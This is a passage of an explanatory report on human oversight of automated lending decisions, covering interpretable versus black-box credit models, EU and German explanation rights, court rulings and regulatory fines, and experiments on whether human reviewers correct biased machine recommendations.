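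### What people still have to do

People have to choose what the model predicts, and their choice affects who gets loans. A lender might count a borrower as bad if she is ever 30 days late, or only if she fails to repay. A gig worker with uneven income who is 30 days late twice but repays in full is a bad borrower under the first definition and a good one under the second. No calculation can settle which definition is right. People also have to set the cutoff and decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

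Testing has to start before the model declines anyone, and the testers need the authority to make the lender act on their findings. Black and colleagues found that many fair-lending teams at American banks lack that authority. After launch, someone has to keep monitoring defaults, approvals and overrides. Green also proposes that agencies check whether overrides differ by race.

Someone must also be able to stop the system, and the lender needs a plan for handling applications when that happens. If the hypothetical lender suspended its automatic declines, 3,000 more files a month would go to two officers who are already fully occupied with 1,000. At 19 minutes each, the extra files would take 950 hours a month. Unless the lender keeps an older scorecard ready or can borrow staff, the person in charge will be under heavy pressure to leave a faulty model running.

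## Whether human oversight requires interpretable models

A person who can overrule a lender's model, or stop it, needs some way to tell when it is wrong. Some people conclude that human oversight rules out black-box models. Their argument has four steps:

1. Oversight is real only if the reviewer can judge whether an output is wrong.
2. To judge that, she needs the model's reasons for the output.
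3. Only an interpretable model gives its true reasons, because an after-the-fact explanation of a black box may misstate it.
4. Where the law requires human oversight, lenders may therefore use only interpretable models.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an after-the-fact explanation of a black-box model must be wrong about the model in some cases, because if it always matched, the lender could use the explanation as its model instead. If the explanation matches the model for 90% of the invented lender's 3,000 automatic declines, it is wrong about 300 of them, and an officer can't tell which.

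Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Wisconsin judges may use in sentencing. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race may have mattered only in the simple model, because that model could not represent how COMPAS seems to treat age. COMPAS's formula is secret, so outsiders could not settle the question by reading it.

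Rudin's proposal is milder than the argument's conclusion. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. That would still allow a black box that predicted better, although she thinks such cases are rare for data like credit records, where each column already has a meaning. Accuracy comparisons can test whether she is right.

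### Correcting a wrong input

Suppose a man applies for a car loan from a lender that uses an interpretable scorecard. Every applicant starts with 500 points. He gains 70 for paying on time and 20 for low debt, and loses 5 for a fairly new credit file and 30 for recent credit applications. His total is 555, below the cutoff of 575, so the system declines him.

The officer who reviews the case sees that recent credit applications lowered the applicant's score the most and opens his credit report. It lists six applications in two weeks, all for car loans. He was comparing interest rates, and the lender's policy is to count such a search as one application. Each application takes off 5 points, so he should have lost 5 points instead of 30. The corrected total is 580, and she approves the loan.

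She could have done the same with a black-box model by changing the number of applications from six to one and running the model again. If his estimated probability of default fell from 11% to 9%, and the lender's limit was 10%, he would pass. She would need to see the inputs and rerun the model, but not to follow the calculation.

The scorecard helped her by showing her where to look. A model with 500 inputs wouldn't do that, but software could change each input in turn and list the changes that would reverse the decision. Each rerun produces the model's own output, so Rudin's objection to approximations doesn't apply. The search can still miss two errors that reverse the decision only when both are corrected.

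Other kinds of explanation can mislead. Suppose the black box also gave the man 555 points, 20 too few, after deducting 30 only because he had both several recent applications and a new file. A popular method based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit in game theory, would typically attribute 15 points to each. He might conclude that correcting the applications would raise his score only to 570 and give up. In fact, the correction would remove the whole deduction and raise his score to 585. The method divides the deduction between the two factors but does not show how correcting one would change his score.

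### Disputing a weight

Suppose the six applications were real. The man moved to the country last year, and lenders kept declining him because his record was short. He thinks 30 points is too much to lose for those applications. With the scorecard, he and the officer can at least see what they disagree about. A deduction of 10 would have put him at 575, which is enough.

To judge whether a scorecard deducts the right amount for recent credit applications, the lender has to look at how people repaid, because seeing the weight is not enough. Suppose 10% of borrowers with scores around 580 default, but only 6% of those among them with six or more recent applications do. The scorecard is then deducting too much for applications. If both groups default at 10%, the deduction is about right. The lender can run the same check on a black-box model by comparing predicted and actual defaults among people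 with many applications.

An officer with one file and 19 minutes can't run this check, and she can't fairly waive the deduction for this man while keeping it for everyone else in his position. Whoever supervises the whole system should therefore handle disputes about weights. An interpretable model makes these disputes easier to start, because people can see the number they object to, but it doesn't settle them, as the student lender Earnest's allegedly untested scorecard suggests.

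Reasons are more useful when the officer has a fact from outside the file. Suppose the man shows her $15,000 in savings. The scorecard gives no points for savings, so she can count them in full. A black box that uses bank balances may have counted them already, so approving him because of them could count them twice. A list of inputs would show her that the model uses balances, but not how much they helped him. Rudin makes a similar point about judges, who have to combine a risk score with facts it may or may not include.

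A loan officer could avoid the problem by underwriting the loan from scratch without looking at the score. But when she and the model disagree, she has to decide whether her assessment or the score left something out, and that is hard if she can't see what affected the score. So the claim that a reviewer needs reasons holds fairly well for an officer who weighs a whole file. It is weaker for one who corrects a record, and weakest for a supervisor who compares results across thousands of loans.

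### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's articles on transparency do not limit lenders to interpretable models. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the lender to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the features that help explain the output. Under Article 14(4)(c), the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. The reference to these tools would make little sense if the Act allowed only models that people can follow unaided.

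Even so, the requirement to interpret the output correctly is demanding. A lender would have trouble showing that its officers meet it if it gives them a tool like the one that split 30 points into 15 and 15. The lender can keep its black-box model, but it is responsible for the quality of the explanation.

Article 86 gives the person affected a right to have the lender explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (SmarterArticles, 2026, *The Hollow Explanation*). A lender with a black-box model could tell the man that the score decided his case and that recent applications and a new file counted most against him, provided this was true.

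Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so most consumer borrowers will rely on the GDPR or the credit directive. It could matter more for mortgages, which the directive does not cover. If an officer with real influence over the decision declines a mortgage after reading a high-risk system's score, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and Article 86 may be the applicant's only right to an explanation. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements that the EU postponed to December 2027, so lenders should check its starting date separately.

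### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The leading ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The bureau told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

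The Vienna court that had to enforce her rights asked an expert what the bureau should disclose. He said it should give her the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. He also said it should give her a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over a year, so that she could check the bureau's answer.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result in her case. The bureau must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty to explain a system applies however complex the system is.

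This makes things harder for lenders with either kind of model. Lenders can't excuse a black box by saying that nobody understands it, and they can't just send the applicant a copy of an interpretable 200-line scorecard, even though every line is true.

The Court also indicated that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the man with six applications, the lender could write, "With one recent application instead of six, we would have approved your loan." SmarterArticles notes that this resembles counterfactual explanations, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularized in a 2018 paper. The lender can check such a statement by rerunning the model with the changed data, so it can give a true reason even if the model is not interpretable.

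A true statement of this kind can still be useless. The lender could truthfully tell the man that it would have approved him if his credit file had been ten years older, without revealing the error he could have corrected. The Court's phrase "actually applied" may limit the lender's choice of explanation. It also gives Rudin's criticism some legal weight, since an after-the-fact explanation that misstates the model does not describe what the lender actually applied.

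Trade secrecy no longer blocks the right altogether. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access in such cases. The authority or court can therefore check a model that the applicant never sees. CK's problem was that the bureau had told her things that did not match its own assessment, not that the model was too complex. An interpretable model would have helped her only if the bureau had shown it to her.

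### The passenger-records judgment

The Court of Justice came closest to excluding opaque systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a June 2022 judgment on an EU directive under which airlines give passenger records to the authorities. Software compares the records with police databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals, and a person has to review each match.

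The Court reasoned that criteria are not pre-determined if the system can change them by itself. The directive therefore rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process" (quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*), including the criteria and their weights. The Court also reasoned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. According to a 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, the Court thought this could deprive people of the effective judicial protection that Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

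Readers disagree about how much this forbids. *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, interprets it as barring authorities from using black-box machine learning to assign risk scores to passengers. Another post on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the passage rather ambiguous and interprets it as allowing machine learning under very strict conditions.

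The reasoning about self-learning systems applies only weakly to lending because it depends on the word "pre-determined", which neither the GDPR nor the credit directive uses for lenders' models. It also classifies models differently from Rudin, since a simple scorecard modifies itself if its software adjusts the points every night with nobody checking, while a 500-tree model that the lender trains, tests and then leaves unchanged does not.

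The Court's point about opacity could apply beyond passenger screening, because Article 47 protects anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. An applicant who suspects that a lender's model discriminated against her could argue that no court can check a system nobody understands. The lender would answer that an expert can rerun the model for the court. The Court wrote only that opacity "might" prevent understanding, and it was judging the state's screening of millions of travelers who were under no suspicion. Its 2025 judgment on credit scoring did not cite the passenger judgment, and the remedy it described was a better explanation. The passenger judgment would help an applicant most against a lender that could give no reason for its decision.

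### Germany's rule on criteria and weights

Germany has gone further than the Court by requiring score-makers to disclose weights. Since 20 November 2026, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official gazette, has let a person ask whoever calculates her score for:

- the personal data and criteria behind it
- the weights of the criteria, and categories of criteria, that influenced it most
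- how informative the score is
- the scores themselves and who received them

The company must keep this information for a year. The person may also contest a decision based on the score and have a human decide.

A lender with the 500-point scorecard could answer in a few lines by listing the points, which are the weights. A black box has no fixed weight for recent applications. The one in the earlier example deducted 30 points for them from a man with a new credit file but would deduct none from a man with an old one. The lender could report an average effect over all applicants or an estimate for this one, but the statute does not specify whether either counts as a weight. Until courts decide, a cautious lender has a practical reason to prefer an interpretable model, though no duty to use one.

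The third item on the list is less useful to an applicant than it sounds. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the parliamentary committee's report on the bill, suggests that companies could give a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. They should also compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population. A Gini coefficient describes the whole model, so the man with six applications would learn nothing from it about his 30 points. Another part of § 37a is closer to his complaint. It allows only data that are demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognized statistical method, and it applies equally to scorecards and black-box models.

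It is still unclear how many lenders must make these disclosures for their own models. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected that the draft went further than the SCHUFA judgment, which concerned only scores from outside bureaus, and saw no justification for this. Parliament nevertheless adopted wording that covers anyone who scores a person's future behavior to decide on a contract with that person. The committee's cost estimate suggests narrower coverage, since it assumes that about a dozen companies will have to adapt their systems. It also allows 15 minutes for each of 20,000 challenges a year, a number based on a guess that 5% of people with an unfavorable report will contest it.

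The gazette text confirms that § 30(6) of the German version of the credit directive gives a right to human intervention when the credit check "involves" automated processing, as in the directive, and not only when the check is based on it.

In April 2025, before § 37a took effect, the regional court in Bayreuth ordered similar disclosure. It told a credit bureau to reveal how, and with what weight, each item of a woman's data entered her score, and it held that trade secrecy was no defense (LG Bayreuth, 2025). Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The consumer federation vzbv also maintains in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that bureaus must show which data affect a score and how, and can't make a blanket claim of secrecy. SCHUFA planned to introduce a simpler score in 2026 that people could see online (Logan, *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*).

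### Fines for unexplained refusals

German regulators have fined banks for poor explanations without objecting to the kind of model they used. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank. It had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and would not tell him why when he asked. The commissioner explained that the customer could not meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to his case (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2023). An officer who reviewed his application with no more information than he had would have had much the same difficulty.

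The Hamburg regulator imposed a larger fine, €492,000, on a financial company in September 2025. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and then failed to respond properly when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which the regulator had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. Thomas Fuchs, the commissioner, said that an organization whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way they can understand. A bank that used a simple points scorecard could break that rule just as easily if its customer service department were careless.

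### The 2026 papers and the replies

In several papers published in 2026, researchers doubt that technical explanations can do what these laws require of them. SmarterArticles describes three criticisms. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction". Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed academic work that tries to connect explanation methods with legal requirements and found that most of it fails. Researchers in Germany argue that the mathematics of the most popular methods prevents them from showing whether a decision was wrong.

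If these critics are right, a chart of Shapley values is not necessarily an explanation in the legal sense. The applicant needs to know what to dispute, and a chart that splits a deduction between two facts may lead her to dispute neither. Officers who review decisions using the same chart have the same problem. This supports Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations.

But the point about wrong decisions applies to interpretable models too. The scorecard accurately shows a deduction of 30 points even if the bureau has miscounted the man's applications or the weight is far too heavy. Somebody has to compare the record with the facts to find the miscount, and look at repayment data to find the bad weight. Even a faithful account of how a model reached its output cannot replace either check, and a lender can make both with a black box.

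Defenders of black boxes can add that the law does not require a complete account of the model. The Court of Justice rejected the full formula as an adequate explanation and suggested that telling the applicant what would have changed the result might be enough. A lender that reruns the model, reports the changes that matter and corrects the inputs may therefore meet that standard without a Shapley chart. Critics can reply that the lender still chooses which changes to report, and that the applicant cannot know what it left out.

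An interpretable model has its clearest advantage here. If a lender publishes its scorecard, the man can add up his own points and see that one application instead of six would have given him 580. With a black box, he has to trust the lender's rerun or persuade a regulator or court to repeat it. The lender could let applicants rerun their own files online, but it might refuse because this, like publishing a scorecard, would also show dishonest applicants which facts to misstate.

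## Whether human reviewers catch unfair machine recommendations

A loan officer may accept an unfair recommendation even when she can see the reasons for it, and she may reject a fair one. Researchers have tested both risks in experiments, and a few have studied judges and child-welfare staff at work. Most of the experiments give little evidence that a human final say makes a system fair. The best evidence that it does comes from experienced staff who had information the machine lacked.

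### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, distinguishes two errors. A reviewer can fail to correct wrong advice or can override correct advice. Automation bias leads to the first error. The second can come from a general distrust of machines, called algorithm aversion, or from selective rejection, which means accepting advice that fits one's existing beliefs and rejecting the rest.

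When officers defer to a model because of automation bias, their decisions reproduce any gap in its recommendations. Suppose the invented lender refers 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group deserve a loan. An unfair model recommends approving 50 from the first group and 40 from the second. Officers who accept every recommendation approve 10 fewer loans for the second group, a gap that careful officers would have avoided. But if officers working alone would have approved 50 and 30, accepting the model's advice cuts the gap from 20 to 10.

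Selective rejection can also make outcomes either more or less fair. Officers can create a gap between groups that a fair model treated alike, as the overrides at the invented lender did. But officers who know that an unfair model underrates the second group might reverse 10 wrong declines and close the gap.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested both risks in 2023 with hiring and lending professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported the results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and a longer 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

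The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also played a trust game that represented a loan. The player received 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and could send back any amount up to 300. Players sent back 108 points on average.

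The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and its recommendations strongly favored men and mildly favored Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. For lending, the generic model was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. The researchers had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.

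Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 saw advice from the fair AI and 477 saw advice from the generic one. Everyone saw six facts about each applicant, and those with an AI also saw its grade for each fact and an overall grade.

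Before choosing, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. The researchers also told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so a banker earned what the borrower sent back.

### How often they followed the advice

When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the AI in one pair out of ten and choosing at random in the other nine would give the same result.

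This figure reconciles two JRC summaries. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness. Both are true because people rarely followed either AI, and followed the two about equally often. Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, though a reader of the 2025 summary alone could easily conclude that the professionals had obeyed a discriminatory AI.

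The 2024 summary adds that people ignored the advice in line with their own discriminatory preferences. The data only partly support this. Professionals who said they preferred Italians chose Italians more often, but the link between stated preference and choice was about as strong without an AI as with either AI.

Ignoring the advice also cost the bankers money. Those who decided alone got back 109 points on average for each 100 they lent, about what they would have got by choosing at random. Those with the fair AI got back 107, but would have got 115 by following every recommendation. For the generic AI, the figures were 110 and 120. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants.

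The professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one discriminated. How much they said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. A lender may therefore learn little by asking its officers whether they check the model's output.

### What happened to gender and nationality bias

The regression in the 2025 report implies that professionals who decided alone chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. In this group, German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals chose the Italian about 51% of the time. These figures combine hiring and lending. Taken separately, the bankers showed no clear bias by gender or nationality, so the experiment is weaker evidence about lending than its size suggests.

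With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, so the "reduced gender bias" in the summaries means that men did better. Although the fair AI gave nationality no weight, it did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

The generic AI shifted choices toward men and toward Germans. The 2024 paper describes this as discrimination against women, while a passage in the 2025 report describes it as less discrimination against men. The report's breakdown by sex helps explain the difference. Among male professionals, the generic AI turned a bias against men into a bias against women, and the effect was weaker among female professionals. The report is inconsistent about whether the generic AI influenced Italian or German professionals more.

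Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. This is reasonable, since its users discriminated against Italians more than people who had no AI. But the comparison leaves out what would have happened if the AI had decided alone. If it always picked the man when a man and a woman competed, women would win none of these pairs. If the professionals followed it in one pair out of ten and otherwise picked the woman 54% of the time, women would win about 49%. On this rough calculation, the human final say removed most of the AI's gender bias, but only because people ignored most of its advice, including the sound advice about income. Ignoring the AI also kept their own nationality bias in place when the AI was fair.

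The test under European law is whether a person had real influence on the decision. These professionals clearly did, but their influence did not reliably make the results fairer or more accurate.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason is that they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

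### Risk scores in front of the public and judges

Earlier American experiments had found that people can make both kinds of error against the same group. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied predictions about defendants awaiting trial. They trained a model on five facts, including age and earlier arrests but not race. In June 2018, 554 online workers each read profiles of 25 defendants, which included race, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score.

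Green and Chen measured the score's influence by dividing the change in people's estimates by the gap between the score and the estimates people made without it. If people without the score estimated 30%, the score was 50%, and people who saw it estimated 40%, the influence was 10 / 20, or 0.5. When the score was higher than the estimates made without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants. If it raised the estimate for a white defendant by 10 points, it would raise the estimate for a comparable Black defendant by about 12.6 points.

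People were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was Black. They therefore accepted high risk scores for Black defendants too readily and rejected low ones too often. Their predictions were less accurate than the score they had seen, and tended to be worse the more confident they were.

The researchers also ran experiments on lending. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that people who saw risk scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk. Greater caution can widen the gap between groups even if a loan officer treats everyone alike. Suppose she would normally accept a 10% chance of default but refuses anyone above 8% after seeing a risk score. A group with more applicants between 8% and 10% will lose more loans.

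Judges have often given risk scores little weight. Kentucky has required risk assessments in pretrial release decisions since 2011. In a study of the change that Green and Chen describe, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back toward its old level. That study found no effect on racial disparities, but studies that Green later cited found that scores widened them, so the evidence on race is mixed.

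Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who saw risk scores when they sentenced people for felonies. Walter cites their finding that incarceration would have been considerably lower, with no loss of public safety, if the judges had followed the recommendations. But the judges departed from them partly because they tended to treat youth as a reason for leniency, while the tool gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend. Calling that an error assumes that a sentence should depend only on the risk of another crime. A loan officer has a narrower task, so it is easier to tell when she is wrong to depart from the score.

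### What the Allegheny County screeners caught

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016 the county has used a tool that scores calls to its child-abuse hotline from 1 to 20, based on the family's public records. A call screener sees the score and decides whether to recommend an investigation.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happened when a software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Walter cites the study as a reason to keep human oversight.

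*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of one county's child welfare decisions, which workers made with the help of an algorithmic tool. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation was 9% with workers deciding, and would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone. In interviews, workers described looking at the family's whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

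A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, since some of the calls that workers screened out may have deserved an investigation. The study's results on accuracy were less clear-cut. It compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, so it can't show whether the workers would have done as well without it.

Among other advantages over the professionals in the JRC experiment, the screeners heard what the caller alleged, which the tool did not use. The JRC's professionals saw the same six facts as the AI. An officer with a card statement showing a $10,000 limit is in the screeners' position, but an officer who rereads the form the model has already scored is closer to the JRC's professionals.

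The screeners had also used the tool for months or years, long enough to learn where it went wrong. The JRC's professionals made 12 choices and never found out the results. Walter describes a laboratory experiment he co-authored, in which feedback on past decisions helped people spot a biased algorithm and make better decisions. Explaining the algorithm helped more people spot the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback is harder to provide in lending, because a borrower may take a year to default and the lender doesn't learn whether declined applicants would have repaid.

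The Allegheny evidence is limited to one county and one tool, and the screeners knew researchers and journalists were paying attention to their work.

### When people and AI together do better

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference.

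A model can improve a person's decisions even when the two together do worse than the model alone. For example, an officer might be right 70% of the time on her own and 77% of the time with a model that is right 80% of the time on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues found this kind of loss mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people alone were better than the AI alone, and tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

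For most loan applications, a lender should therefore expect adding an officer to make decisions less accurate, because models generally forecast repayment well from a credit file. An officer could help only where she knows more than the model. The pooled experiments measured performance and mostly did not ask whether errors fell more heavily on one group, so their average can't show whether officers make decisions fairer. A lender might reasonably accept slightly less accurate decisions if its officers reliably closed an unjustified gap between groups, as the Allegheny workers may have done.

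### Résumé screeners and biased recommendations

A more recent experiment found far more deference to machine recommendations than the JRC had. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (October 2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to sales engineer. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers signaled candidates' race through names and student societies, and matched the main candidates' work histories for quality.

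People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no machine recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favored one group, people favored it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common American stereotypes or contradicted them. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes swayed. When people took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype 13% more often.

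The experiment used simulated recommendations, some of them based on the behavior of language models. In one condition, the recommendations favored white candidates as often as language models had in a separate screening exercise, which was 83.5% of the time for high-status jobs with white and Black candidates. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a bias that language models have, but participants could not question a model or read an argument it had written for them.

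The difference from the JRC's 55% may come from the candidates. Wilson and colleagues gave people candidates of similar quality, so the AI's suggestion could break a tie. The JRC's applicants differed in income and education, and its professionals had just written down what they wanted in an applicant. The professionals also knew how the designers had built the AI. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which of these mattered most. If people do follow the AI more in close cases, that is a problem for lenders, who mostly refer close cases to officers.

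Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people can't adequately identify and correct AI bias, and that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short. Its results support this for screeners who work quickly and have only the résumé to go on. The Allegheny studies are a reason not to extend the conclusion to every reviewer.

### What the experiments cannot show about loan officers

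The JRC's bankers earned €4.40 on average. A real loan officer who approves a bad loan may cost the invented lender $4,500 and have to explain it to her manager, and an examiner may compare her files across racial groups. Higher stakes could make her check the score more carefully, but they could also make her follow it, because a manager is less likely to blame her for a loss on a loan the model recommended. We can't tell which effect is stronger from studies of online workers or short surveys of professionals.

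The tasks were also simpler than lending. Participants in the JRC experiment could not ask for a document or phone an applicant, and they had to lend to one of two people, so they never decided whether to lend at all. Players who send back points in a game are a rough substitute for borrowers, who may lose their jobs. On the other hand, 12 choices are too few for boredom to set in, while an officer who reads 25 files a day, most of them with a sound recommendation, may become less careful over the months.

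The bias was probably easier to see than it would be at a bank. The generic AI put a grade next to the word "male" or "female", and the researchers had warned its users about the bias. A lender's model is more likely to disadvantage a group indirectly, through an input such as the college default rate. If professionals made no special allowance for a bias they had been warned about, there is little reason to expect loan officers to catch one that shows up only in totals across many applicants.

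Field data could help answer some of these questions, but employers rarely share it. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the résumé experiment, told HCAMag that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" (*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Lenders at least record who repaid, so researchers can check some lending decisions against repayment.

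## What happened to borrowers when lenders automated or kept discretion

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they declined, so it is hard to tell whether a model or a loan officer decides better. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose the invented lender wants to know whether its model would have decided 1,000 old applications better than its officers did. The officers approved 500 applicants, and 50 of them defaulted. The model would also have approved 500, including 350 of the same people, 28 of whom defaulted. The other 22 defaults were among the 150 applicants whom only the officers approved. The lender has no repayment records for the 150 whom only the model would have approved. The model's decisions would have been better only if fewer than 22 of those people would have defaulted.

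The lender could guess whether declined applicants would have repaid by looking at borrowers with similar files. But the officers may have declined them for something the file doesn't show, such as a phone call in which an applicant admitted she was about to lose her job. The guess would then make the model look better than it is.

A second difficulty is that "automation" covers three changes a lender can make separately. The lender can take decisions away from staff, replace a simple scorecard with a more complex model, or add new data about applicants. If the invented lender stopped referring files to officers but kept its five-fact scorecard, it would only remove discretion. If its officers kept the final say but saw scores from a 500-tree model, only the formula would change.

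### Pandemic loans with no credit risk

The best evidence on removing staff discretion comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), through which the United States government guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The government covered any default in full, so lenders had no reason to care about repayment. It also fixed the size of each loan at 2.5 times monthly payroll and paid lenders a fee. Lenders still chose whom to serve, and many received far more applications than they could process. A gap in lending between groups could not reflect expected losses, so the missing repayment records don't matter.

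Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) loans made from April 2020 to February 2021. Fintech lenders, which work mostly online and by software, made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses. Because fintech lenders differ from other lenders in many ways, the researchers also looked at smaller banks that handed their paperwork to a software company partway through the program. Black-owned businesses had received 4.4% of these banks' PPP loans. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate.

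Some of the increase had nothing to do with prejudice. Lenders earned a 5% fee on loans of up to $350,000, so a $15,000 loan brought in $750, which doesn't pay for much staff time. Software made small loans worthwhile, and Black-owned businesses tended to need small loans. After the researchers allowed for loan size, location and other business characteristics, 4.3 percentage points of the increase remained. They attribute part of this to less discrimination, because automation had a larger effect in places with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by racist Google searches, tests of bias and other indicators.

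Black owners might also have applied more often to fintech lenders. To account for this, Howell and colleagues used about 280,000 completed applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent to banks and fintech lenders more or less at random. Fintech lenders showed no racial gap, but at conventional lenders, Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points (12.3%) less likely to get the loan than similar businesses.

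The researchers inferred owners' race from names and locations, and one of them works for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders. The more important limit is that the software checked payroll records and did not predict default. The study is good evidence that staff treated applicants unequally when they chose whose file to handle first, but not that a scoring model treats groups fairly.

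### Access to mortgages and their price

Mortgage researchers have found another way to account for credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, charge lenders for the risk of default according to a set schedule, so two borrowers with the same charge should cost the lender the same. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) used this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* to estimate that Black and Latino borrowers paid an extra 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing. On a $300,000 purchase loan, 7.9 basis points is about $237 in the first year.

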